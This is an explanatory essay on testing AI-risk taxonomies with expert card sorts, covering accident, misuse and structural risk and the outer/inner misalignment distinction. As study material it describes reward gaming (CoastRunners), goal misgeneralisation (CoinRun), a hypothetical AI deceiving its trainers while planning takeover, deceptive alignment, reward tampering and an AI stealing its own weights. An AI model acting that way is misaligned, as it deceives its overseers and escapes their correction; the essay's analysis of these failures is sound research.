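# Validating taxonomies of AI risk and alignment failure with structured expert sorting

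## Why do researchers disagree over accident, misuse and structural risk?

By the late 2010s, people usually divided the dangers of AI by intention. Misuse meant harm that someone set out to cause with an AI system, and an accident meant harm from the system that nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published in Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave deepfakes for political disruption as a stock example of misuse, and a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes as a stock example of an accident. They thought the division had been useful but missed a great deal.

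Researchers who add a structural category object that "accident" and "misuse" describe only the last step before the harm, meaning the system that went wrong or the person who abused the tool. This focus favours remedies at the same step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the culpable. But a technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people act. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to widen a war that few of them wanted, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it makes hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a defensively minded state has a reason to strike early in a crisis,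 and the war that follows need not involve any AI weapons.

To identify structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would change if one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, the risk comes from the incentives and the environment, which social scientists call structure. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

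### A third category, or a way of looking at every case?

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" mainly offers a "structural perspective" to complement the accident and misuse perspectives. Its best example only works if a single case can be an accident and also have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

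However, the nuclear example involves neither misuse nor malfunction, so classifying it requires a new category, and by the end of the article Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves write of "structural risks". Some readers took the structural perspective to be a category. For example, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists "accident, misuse, and structural risks" and cites their article for the third.

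Dafoe was later among the many authors of a Google DeepMind paper on safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most tasks. There Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas of risk:

- misuse, where the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent;
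- mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm;
- structural risks, where many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented the harm.

The last of these turns the 2019 counterfactual into a definition. The Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original example of why structure matters, arguably falls outside structural risk as Shah and colleagues define it, because leaving one safety control on would have saved the pedestrian.

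The category "accident" has also split in two. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda, counted harmful behaviour caused by a wrongly specified objective as an accident. In Shah and colleagues' 2025 scheme, the same failure is misalignment if the system in some sense knew what it was doing, and they note in a footnote that their notion of knowing is very expansive. They deliberately grouped risks by which remedies apply, and they state that the four areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help it steal its own weights, which belongs under two headings. These headings, which they decline to call a categorisation, are poorly suited to classifying cases, but people will use them for that anyway.

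### Krueger's objection and the replies

In a short post titled *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked people to stop drawing this older distinction without caveats. (X-risk is existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.) He expects people to deploy AI recklessly or negligently when they should know better, and in some cases do. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves them by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk for a large personal benefit. Between intent and pure accident, the law recognises known side effects, recklessness and negligence, and Krueger's post includes a slide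 on such grades of culpability.

Many of the replies were about what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth said that it made him think of an obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, went further and said that for a deployed product "accident" assigns blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no one in particular was at fault. This is the opposite of Krueger's argument, and Krueger granted that it was a good point. Another commenter countered that people in road safety are giving up the word because it excuses drivers. Competent speakers hear "accident" differently, which is worth considering before using it as a category label.

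Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger offered the more serious defence, which was of the distinction between accident and misuse rather than the word "accident". Byrnes contrasted an AGI killing everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on with an AGI killing everyone as those people wanted. Byrnes reported that newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI catastrophe is about the second case, even after many corrections, and argued that people therefore need a way to say which one they mean. Bensinger called the concepts "very natural" and gave a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to use an AI to become dictator but fails to control it, the case counts as an accident because that person's wishes made no difference to the outcome.

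That defence seems right in part. Whether anyone wanted the outcome is a real difference between cases, and it affects what to do, since a technique for making AI systems follow their developers' wishes helps with the first event but not the second. But accident and misuse don't cover every case, as Byrnes came to agree. Suppose two countries fight a war with an AGI on each side, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because the generals wanted to win and accepted deaths, and the systems did as they were told. Bensinger's test is whether the developers intended the bad result, which would seem to make the same war an accident. Krueger commented that intentions are incomplete specifications, so whether somebody intended an outcome often has no clear answer.

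Researchers also differ on whose intention counts. Byrnes meant the people who press "run", Bensinger meant the developers, and Shah and colleagues define misuse by the user's intention rather than the developer's. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a hacker who uses a commercial model to attack a power grid is committing misuse. Under a literal reading of Bensinger's, the attack is an accident, because the developer never wanted it. Bensinger surely did not mean that, but someone working from the definition alone could not know this.

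Krueger later added that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, more than to the words themselves. His critics had little left to dispute on that narrower point.

### What "mostly" means

Sam Clarke, a governance researcher who wrote the primer on structural risk that Krueger's post links to, considered classifying cases with several causes by their largest cause, but gave up the idea. In the primer, Clarke had treated structure as a way of looking at any risk, and had warned that on this reading it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural. Krueger recommends the primer but, in the same post, puts that share at "the large majority". When a reader objected to a passage that described the Uber crash as an accident, Clarke agreed that it was not simply that. Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives,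 and often through a mix of all three. A case could be called misuse if the cause is mostly malice, an accident if it is mostly incompetence, and structural if it is mostly incentives, but Clarke thought it "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means", and the whole exercise had come to seem unnecessary and confusing.

Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) is the most sustained attempt to give structural risk a separate definition. Kilian defines it as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI is developed and deployed within a wider social and technical system, including chains of mutual reaction, incentives and imbalances of power. He distinguishes three sorts. In the first, a feature of society comes before the hazard, as when a race between companies leads one to release a misaligned model without proper testing. In the second, the AI system comes first, as when an AI helps someone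 design a bioweapon. The third is a feedback loop, such as an arms race in which each side uses the other's investment to justify its own.

Under the older labels, the untested model is an accident and the bioweapon is misuse, as Kilian accepts. Kilian introduces structural risks as "a distinct category", but goes on to say that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and that the idea may be clearer as a perspective. The definition therefore works well for its purpose, which is to get analysts to trace causes further back, but it helps very little in deciding which cases are not structural.

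The same event can be classed as both an accident and a structural failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a model of an accident, in which a faulty seal led to disaster despite good intentions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a case study of how organisations drift towards failure for structural reasons. The two accounts of what happened are compatible, but they stop at different points in the chain of causes.

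*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks, uses a decision tree to assign each case to exactly one category. Users of the tree answer whose actions led to the harm, whether the actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The counterpart to structural risk is "diffusion of responsibility", which covers technology that no single institution was primarily responsible for creating. One instance is the 2010 flash crash, in which many firms' trading algorithms interacted to wipe over a trillion dollars off US stocks within minutes. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a tidy classification proves nothing by itself, since risks could also be sorted exhaustively by whether the day of the month is a prime number. The tree also removes overlap only if people answer its questions the same way, and "primarily responsible" seems to leave room for judgement, much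 as "mostly" does.

### What a survey of probabilities can show

One might hope to get round all this by asking experts which dangers they expect. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did so. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a rate of 56%. Respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

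- **Superintelligence**, after Nick Bostrom's book: a single system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like"**, an essay by Paul Christiano: training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Part 1 of the same essay**: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This excludes cases in which either of the first two also occurs.
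- **War** between humans, which AI made catastrophic, but with deliberate human action as the proximate cause.
- **Misuse**, excluding misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI.
- **Other scenarios**.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual answers varied much more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that researchers disagree considerably about which scenarios are most likely.

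They probably do. But the numbers alone cannot establish it, because an answer to such a question mixes two judgements. A respondent has some view of how likely each detailed course of events is, and also some view of which heading that course of events belongs under. Write *p(e)* for the probability that the respondent gives to a course of events *e*, and *f(s|e)* for the share of *e* that the respondent files under scenario *s*. The figure that reaches the survey is

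*r(s)* = Σ *p(e)* × *f(s|e)*, summed over all courses of events.

The survey collects *r* but not *p* or *f*. Byrnes's scenario of a war in which each side has an AGI and everyone dies in the crossfire could be classified as "war", because generals ordered the fighting, or as "other", because no human deliberately brought about that outcome. Three hypothetical respondents might all put the same 60% on the remaining four scenarios.

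| Respondent | Believes: ordinary war | Believes: AGI crossfire | Believes: something else | Files crossfire under | Reports "war" | Reports "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10% | war | 30% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 10% | other | 10% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 0% | 10% | (does not arise) | 30% | 10% |

Respondents A and B expect exactly the same future, but their answers differ by 20 points on both options. A and C give identical answers, although C thinks the crossfire cannot happen. Surveying more people would not help, because each answer mixes what a respondent expects to happen with how they classify it.

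There are signs that this happened in practice. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), Clarke wrote that several respondents had correctly pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. This had already caused trouble in about ten trial runs, where one tester would ask for a change on exclusivity and the next would ask for the old version back. At least a few of the stories that respondents wrote in under "other" were, by their own description, variants of the named scenarios, so part of that 20% may belong under those scenarios instead. Clarke worries that such failures can be "silent", meaning that people answer different questions and whoever adds up the results never finds out. Clarke did not think tighter wording would have solved the problem, because many of the concepts could not yet be divided in a way that most participants would have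 accepted. Clarke later attempted a division in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), but warned that it was not fully satisfying or decisive.

It is unclear how much of the spread comes from how respondents classify scenarios. Classification probably doesn't explain all of it, since a respondent who puts 70% on one scenario most likely does believe something unusual. Scott Alexander (2021), who had seen the unpublished full paper, noted in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that people in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and technical people to failures of optimisation, on the order of 15% against 10%. This smaller pattern is harder to interpret. Each group may know its own dangers best, or it may classify mixed cases under the heading it works on.

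### Definitions, facts and attention

Researchers are having at least three different disputes over these terms, and often could not tell which one they were having. Near the end of an exchange with Krueger, Byrnes was still puzzled and proposed a test. Suppose a browser extension replaced "accident" everywhere with "incident that was not specifically intended & desired" by the people who ran the code. If Krueger no longer objected to the text, the dispute was over a definition. Krueger said that some of the objection would remain, because the new phrase still implies that there is such a thing as "the AGI code", one system with one team behind it. That part of the disagreement is about how catastrophes happen, so changing the words cannot settle it.

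Some disagreements are about definitions, such as whether a known side effect can be an accident, and whether structural risk is a class of cases or an aspect of all cases. Alignment researchers' disagreement over outer and inner misalignment (roughly, whether the training objective was wrong or the system learned a different one) is also at least partly about definitions. Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether AI will reveal where nuclear submarines are, and whether developers racing each other are more likely to cause a disaster than careful developers who make a mistake.

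The third kind of disagreement is over which categories deserve attention, and it can arise even when people agree on what every category contains. The usual example is the divide between "AI ethics", the research community concerned with discrimination, labour, concentrated power and other present harms, and "AI safety", which concentrates on loss of control and catastrophe. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analysed 3,555 papers from both communities, found several shared problems but also argues that the divide shapes which risks governments and firms prioritise and which they sideline. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), many on the ethics side feel that talk of extinction has drawn funds and regulators away from harms that people already suffer, while many on the safety side feel that their critics dismiss the danger without an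 argument. The same essay says the two sides differ mainly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, but settling the facts would not determine how to weigh a present injustice against a possible catastrophe.

A card sort can help with the first kind directly. Its organisers write each case on a card and ask people who did not help create the taxonomy to group the cards. Each card describes what happened, so the sorters don't have to judge whether it is likely. In the terms used above, the card fixes *e*, and the sorter's choice reveals *f*. If half the sorters put the AGI crossfire under misuse and half under structural risk, the boundary between those categories is unclear, however likely anyone thinks such a war is. The worked placement matrix later on uses accident, misuse and structural risk for this reason.

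Sorting can help with disputes over facts only by showing whether researchers classify a case the same way. If they do but still assign it different probabilities, the gap is more likely to reflect a real difference of belief, which they can then argue about. Sorting helps even less with disputes over which risks deserve attention, because a well-defined category may still be trivial. It can, however, show whether a taxonomy has room for both communities' cases or divides one side's concerns into five categories and puts all of the other's into one.

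How much researchers disagree over accident, misuse and structural risk depends on who does the sorting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The two groups are also used to different kinds of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and only about 1% study people. Sorters drawn from only one group might agree closely because they had learned the same habits, so a test of categories meant for the whole field needs sorters from both.

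## Can alignment researchers tell outer from inner misalignment?

"Outer" and "inner" misalignment are two of the most common technical terms in alignment research. Both describe a machine-learning system that pursues something its developers did not want, but they differ in where its development went wrong. Alignment researchers share training, forums and jargon, so they might be expected to apply the terms in the same way.

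*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Developers choose a *base objective*, such as a reward to maximise, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until it scores well. The trained network may search through possible plans and pick those that do best by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intended and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

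A maze example illustrates inner misalignment. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either.

### Two clear cases, and how clear they are

The standard example of outer misalignment comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score meant a good race. But players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still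 scored on average 20% more than human players. The fault was in the reward, because the agent did what the reward encouraged.

The standard example of inner misalignment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to go right, which had always earned the same points in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent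 trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect them anywhere.

The distinction looks useful here, because the boat needs a better reward and the coin agent needs more varied training. But even CoinRun is a clear case of inner misalignment only under a looser definition than Hubinger and colleagues' original, which requires a network that runs its own search. Langosco and colleagues inferred the agent's goal from its movements, which doesn't show that the network runs such a search.

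CoinRun would count as an outer alignment failure under John Wentworth's argument in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Wentworth reasoned that if a system can do well in training and badly in deployment, then the training objective and environment were a poor proxy for what people wanted, which is an outer failure. Hubinger replied that outer alignment concerns only the objective, not the training process. Hubinger also admitted that the 2019 definitions were precise but covered only models that really are optimisers, and that people, Hubinger included, had since stretched them. Wentworth added a note to the post saying that the two had been using different definitions. In the same thread, Hubinger and Rohin Shah each proposed another definition.

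### Shah's quiz

*Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (Shah, 2023) reports a quiz that Shah had given some months earlier to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. They had to classify each of two failures as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous.

In Scenario 1, developers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody has to approve. Programmers explain what they want, and the AI gets a reward when they judge its pull request useful and merge it. Their judgments during training are always correct. Once deployed, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

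In Scenario 2 the training is the same, and the programmers' verdicts are again correct. But the AI noticed that it was in training, and wrote useful pull requests to trick the humans into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

A majority called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost everyone called Scenario 2 inner misalignment. Shah argues that this can't be right, because Scenario 2 is Scenario 1 with more information. If Scenario 2 is clearly inner misalignment, then at least some versions of Scenario 1 are too, so the answer to Scenario 1 must be "inner" or "ambiguous".

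The conflict can hardly have come from different people giving each answer. Shah gives no exact counts, but suppose 7 of 12 researchers called Scenario 1 outer and 11 called Scenario 2 inner. Then at least 7 + 11 − 12 = 6 researchers gave both answers.

A researcher could defend the pair of answers as a best guess. Let *q* be the probability that Scenario 2's story is true, given only what Scenario 1 contains. If Scenario 2 is certainly inner, the probability that Scenario 1 is outer is at most 1 − *q*. A researcher who puts *q* at 30% can therefore be up to 70% confident in "outer", but "outer" cannot be their best guess if they put *q* above 50%.

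All this depends on Scenario 2 being a strict extension of Scenario 1, which one reader of the post doubted. Nothing in Scenario 2 indicates that the AI keeps submitting pull requests after its takeover, so it might have dropped its original task. Shah replied that he had meant the AI to continue the task, and that none of the researchers had raised this objection when he showed them the inconsistency.

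The quiz was in effect a very informal closed sort with two cards. Besides the missing counts, there was no control group that saw only one scenario or saw them in the opposite order. There was also no target category, since Shah thinks neither label fits cleanly. He measured first reactions, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios. He is much less confident that researchers remain confused when they have time to think.

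### Three definitions applied to both scenarios

Shah went through three ways of making the terms precise.

**By objectives.** The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, the *design objective* is what they actually use to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is whatever best describes its behaviour. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between ideal and design, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between design and revealed. In both scenarios, the ideal objective is useful code and the revealed objective is getting pull requests merged by any means. The design objective could be the usefulness of a pull request as a programmer judges it, which matches the ideal and makes both failures inner. It could also be the chance that a programmer clicks "merge", which matches the behaviour and makes both failures outer. The two versions gave identical rewards throughout training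 and differ only on the farms, which never occurred in training. Choosing between them requires saying what reward the programmers *would* have given there. This is easy with CoinRun, because the reward is a line of code that gives 10 points for reaching the coin, wherever it is.

One commenter thought this was the wrong question, because a reward that nobody gave had no effect on the trained model and is therefore an odd basis for classifying the model's failure.

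**By generalisation.** This definition uses only the feedback the system actually received. If that feedback was bad, the failure is outer. If the feedback was good but the system behaved badly in new situations, the failure is inner. The classification therefore depends on what "good" means. If good feedback only has to reward good outputs, both scenarios are inner, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests. If good feedback must also depend on the system's reasons, Scenario 2 becomes outer, because the programmers rewarded work the AI did to deceive them. Scenario 1 becomes ambiguous, because it doesn't include the AI's reasons.

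**By root cause.** Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, suggests asking whether a failure came mainly from incorrect rewards or from inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others. Both affect everything a system does, so Ngo proposes measuring how much developers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. In Scenario 1 every reward was already correct, which suggests inner misalignment. But a few extra training episodes that penalized the AI for coercing a reviewer might have prevented the farms, and it is unclear whether adding those episodes counts as changing the rewards.

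In Scenario 2, the AI deliberately behaves well during training, so rewards based on behaviour have little to correct, and the failure looks like inner misalignment. If developers could base rewards on the network's internal activity and penalise the plotting itself, the same failure would become outer misalignment. Ngo accepts this and considers it an advantage of the definition, because turning inner failures into outer ones is a step towards fixing them. But it makes card sorting awkward, because the right category would depend on which training methods were available at the time. Shah objects that many failures have no single root cause, which is similar to the problem Sam Clarke had with the word "mostly".

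| Definition | Choice made | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Design objective is usefulness as judged by a programmer | inner | inner |
| Objectives | Design objective is the chance of a merge | outer | outer |
| Generalisation | Good feedback rewards good outputs | inner | inner |
| Generalisation | Good feedback rewards good outputs with good reasons | ambiguous | outer |
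| Root cause | Which cause is primary, and which rewards were possible | depends | depends |

Most of the researchers seem to have answered outer for Scenario 1 and inner for Scenario 2, but none of the four definite rows contains that pair. In the fourth row, the extra detail in Scenario 2 is even a reason to answer outer.

### Were the researchers confused?

Since these definitions could not explain the answers, Shah speculated that people were using shortcuts. The shortcut that best fits the answers is to classify a failure by what its description focuses on. Scenario 1 describes a training process and its result, which suggests "outer", while Scenario 2 describes what the model was thinking, which suggests "inner". This shortcut is useless for classifying failures, because most of them involve both a training process that produced a bad model and reasoning by that model that led to harm.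 Another possible shortcut is to call a failure inner whenever the model deliberately deceives people, but anyone using it should have found Scenario 1 ambiguous.

Or the researchers may have been consistent. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has left out nothing relevant, an inference called Gricean implicature. Someone who read Scenario 1 this way would conclude that the AI had not been tricking anyone in training, because Shah would have mentioned it. The two scenarios would then describe different events and could have different labels. Shah finds this plausible but would bet against it. He says nobody understands how AI systems reason internally, so it is normal to describe what a system does without describing its reasoning.

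That may be true of how researchers talk to each other, but people taking a quiz tend to assume that each question gives them enough information to choose a label, even when "ambiguous" is an option. Shah could have tested this by adding a sentence to Scenario 1 saying that nobody knew why the AI had written good code. The designer of a card sort can vary the wording in the same way.

One commenter suspected that the set-up as a whole had influenced the answers. Scenario 1 looked plainly outer, so people asked to choose between outer and inner would expect the next one to be inner, and few would accuse a high-status colleague of asking a trick question in front of their peers. Shah also considered whether people had simply thought Scenario 2 unlikely (the low-*q* defence) and guessed that they hadn't, but another commenter then said this had been more or less their own reasoning.

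### The distinction's defenders

The commenters who classified both scenarios mostly gave compatible answers for the two, but they disagreed with one another. One called both scenarios inner. Another leaned towards outer for both, arguing that the reward had no clear meaning outside training. A third saw both kinds of failure in each, and a fourth, who answered before reading Shah's argument, chose "outer" and "deceptive outer". This is weak evidence because they were a handful of volunteers, but it suggests that reflection can make each person's answers consistent without making people agree.

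The commenter who chose inner for both scenarios had a usable rule, which was that a failure is outer if, at some point in training, the AI was rewarded for actual behaviour that went against the programmer's intention. Neither scenario includes such a reward, so neither is outer under this rule. The commenter limited the rule to training that rewards only external behaviour, and conceded that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful once feedback also takes account of a system's thoughts. Shah thought the definition could be extended by counting as good any feedback that encourages the right action for the right reasons. He objected that most real failures are a complicated mix, and the rule does not settle how many bad rewards make a failure outer.

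Someone else was wary of discouraging the distinction too strongly, because a network that has become an optimiser with its own goal is an important danger and deserves a name. Shah doesn't object to that usage, or to calling the boat race an outer failure and CoinRun an inner one. He wants people to stop forcing every failure into one of the two categories, and to treat the categories as parts of a plan in which developers first build a process that gives good feedback and then look for new situations where the AI would still act badly.

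Alex Turner disputes even a plan of this general kind. According to the summary in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), the plan is to write down what we want almost perfectly in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step includes a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

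### New labels and new boundaries

Many researchers now use terms that sound more descriptive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification", where the goal a developer or user gives is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation", where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Its example of misgeneralisation is the agent that ignores the coin. For misspecification, it cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

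Some cases are still mixed under the new names. Shah and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper, returned to the example of pull requests, where an AI learns to get its code deployed rather than to write good code. This time the human reviewers miss subtle faults. Shah and colleagues list two kinds of cause for the failure, incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition in the model, and warn that these "may not be clearly separable". They also treat deceptive alignment, where an AI knowingly pursues a goal its developers do not want and disempowers people to achieve it, as requiring a flawed specification, a misgeneralised goal and greater capability. Hubinger, by contrast, had told Wentworth that deception is always an inner failure.

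Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with whatever produces its reward, is even harder to place. Ngo thought neither label quite fit and made a third category for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says it can be a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues use an experiment on tampering to illustrate both sources at once. In the experiment, AI systems that had learned minor ways of gaming their training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to rewrite the code for their own reward.

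Some recent schemes divide cases along other lines. *The Shadow Self* (2026) separates misalignment that adversarial inputs bring out, misalignment that appears after further training, and "intrinsic" misalignment. It counts malicious manipulation of inputs as misuse, so it reclassifies earlier examples of "misalignment". Researchers also don't agree on how to define misalignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Ngo and Adam Bales define it by an agent's goals, Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour, and Leonard Dung allows for goals, values or an objective function. The AI in Scenario 2 is misaligned from the moment it starts plotting under a definition based on goals, but arguably only once it acts on the plot under one based on behaviour.

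A more detailed taxonomy, posted on LessWrong, keeps the outer and inner halves and divides them into seven kinds. The five inner ones are:

- **precocious**, where a half-formed optimiser inside the model acquires a goal that reaches beyond training, realises this, and protects the goal from correction;
- **perfect-correlate**, where the AI learns something that always accompanied the true objective in training;
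- **gradient**, where the updates that training makes to the network push it in a biased direction;
- **overfit**, where the AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its goals, for ordinary reasons, do not;
- **underfit**, where the AI fails to follow the objective even in training.

The two outer kinds are **capabilities-based**, where training for ability overrides training for alignment, and **volition-based**, where graders fail to reward what the developers intended, for instance because they make mistakes or lack time. Under this taxonomy, several kinds can occur together. CoinRun seems to be a perfect-correlate case, but the fix that worked, more varied training levels, is close to the one suggested for overfit.

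A commenter objected that gradient misalignment is "definitely a type of outer misalignment". The author agreed that its place was not obvious, but had put it under inner misalignment because it is a reason why an AI might not match its objective function. Another point in the discussion was that if a biased update counts as a specification mistake, so does any inner failure, because the developers could always have specified a better training regime. Wentworth had made a similar argument earlier. With only one person on each side, nobody can tell whether the category is in the wrong place or one reader has an unusual view of it. A closed sort with a few dozen researchers would help to decide.

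## How is a card sort designed so that it can contradict the taxonomy's author?

Whether a card sort can contradict the taxonomy's author depends on choices the organisers make before the sorting begins. The author could easily get a closed sort to support all seven kinds of misalignment by picking a textbook case of each, describing it in the words of its definition, giving the cards to colleagues who had already read the taxonomy, and insisting on one answer per card. Nearly every card would be sorted into its intended category, and gradient misalignment, the disputed kind, would appear as well supported as the others. This doesn't require bad faith, since people do most of it by default when they illustrate their own ideas.

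### Open, closed and hybrid sorts

In a closed sort, the organisers supply the categories and each sorter assigns the cards to them. In an open sort, the sorters get only the cards, and make and name their own groups. PlaybookUX's *Open vs Closed vs Hybrid Card Sorting* defines a hybrid sort as one in which the organisers supply some categories but sorters can add others for cards that don't fit.

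A closed sort can reveal that other people apply the author's definitions differently, but not that nobody else would have divided the cases this way, because sorters must use the author's categories. In an open sort, they create their own. If researchers group thirty AI failures by who was hurt, or by how early someone could have noticed, then accident, misuse and structural risk are not the division that comes to them naturally. They might still apply it well once they had learned it. A hybrid sort is good at finding gaps. If several sorters independently start a new pile for the same cards, which might include Byrnes's war with an AGI on each side, the taxonomy probably lacks a category.

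*Making Sense of Card Sorting* (2005) describes another variant, the repeated sort, in which people sort the same cards again by a new criterion until they run out of criteria. It would suit the dispute over whether structural risk is a category or a perspective. If structural risk is a perspective, sorters should be able to sort once by intention and again by incentives, and the Uber crash should fit easily into a group both times. If it is a category like the other two, most sorters should use all three labels in a single pass.

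*Card Sorting: Current Practices and Beyond*, an essay on website design, recommends starting with an open sort and then using a closed one to validate the result. It argues that researchers are too often convinced that their categories need only minor adjustment, with little evidence that anyone else agrees. In one project, the intended users refused to take part because they found the categories so hard to understand. If the same people do both sorts, the open one has to come first, because they can't forget category names they have already seen. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* describes a study that used that order and then asked participants whether they preferred their own group names, the researchers' names or neither, a question that takes little effort to add.

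### Moore and Benbasat's procedure

The best-known procedure for validating categories by sorting comes from questionnaire design. In *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation*, Moore and Benbasat (1991) wanted to measure how people see a new technology before they adopt it. They began with seven characteristics of innovations, five from earlier research and two of their own. A question written to measure one characteristic may measure another instead, so they pooled new and existing questions and had people sort them in four rounds.

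The researchers write several items for each category and mix them, since items that arrive already grouped would reveal the intended categories. In the open sorts, sorters group the items and label the groups. Denford (2010) writes in *Matrix Kappa* that this stage was meant to confirm that people understood what the categories meant. The researcher decides whether a sorter's label is close enough to the intended one, and Denford warns that this can be quite subjective. In the closed sorts, the sorters receive the categories. Items written for the same category should end up together (convergent validity) and apart from items written for other categories (discriminant validity). Between rounds, the researchers revise whatever went wrong and run the sort again.

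*The Q-Sort Method* (Nahm, Rao and colleagues, 2002) describes two projects that followed this approach, using "Q-sort" to mean a card sort. In both projects, items were printed on cards and a new pair of people sorted them in each round. The hit ratio is the share of placements that fell in the target category.

| Project and round | Cards | Hit ratio | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, round 1 | 163 | 84% | 29 deleted, 25 reworded |
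| Manufacturing, round 2 | 134 | 88% | 29 deleted, 15 reworded |
| Quality management, round 1 | 84 | 84% | unclear items reworded, 4 added |
| Quality management, round 2 | 88 | 82% | 4 reworded, 1 added |
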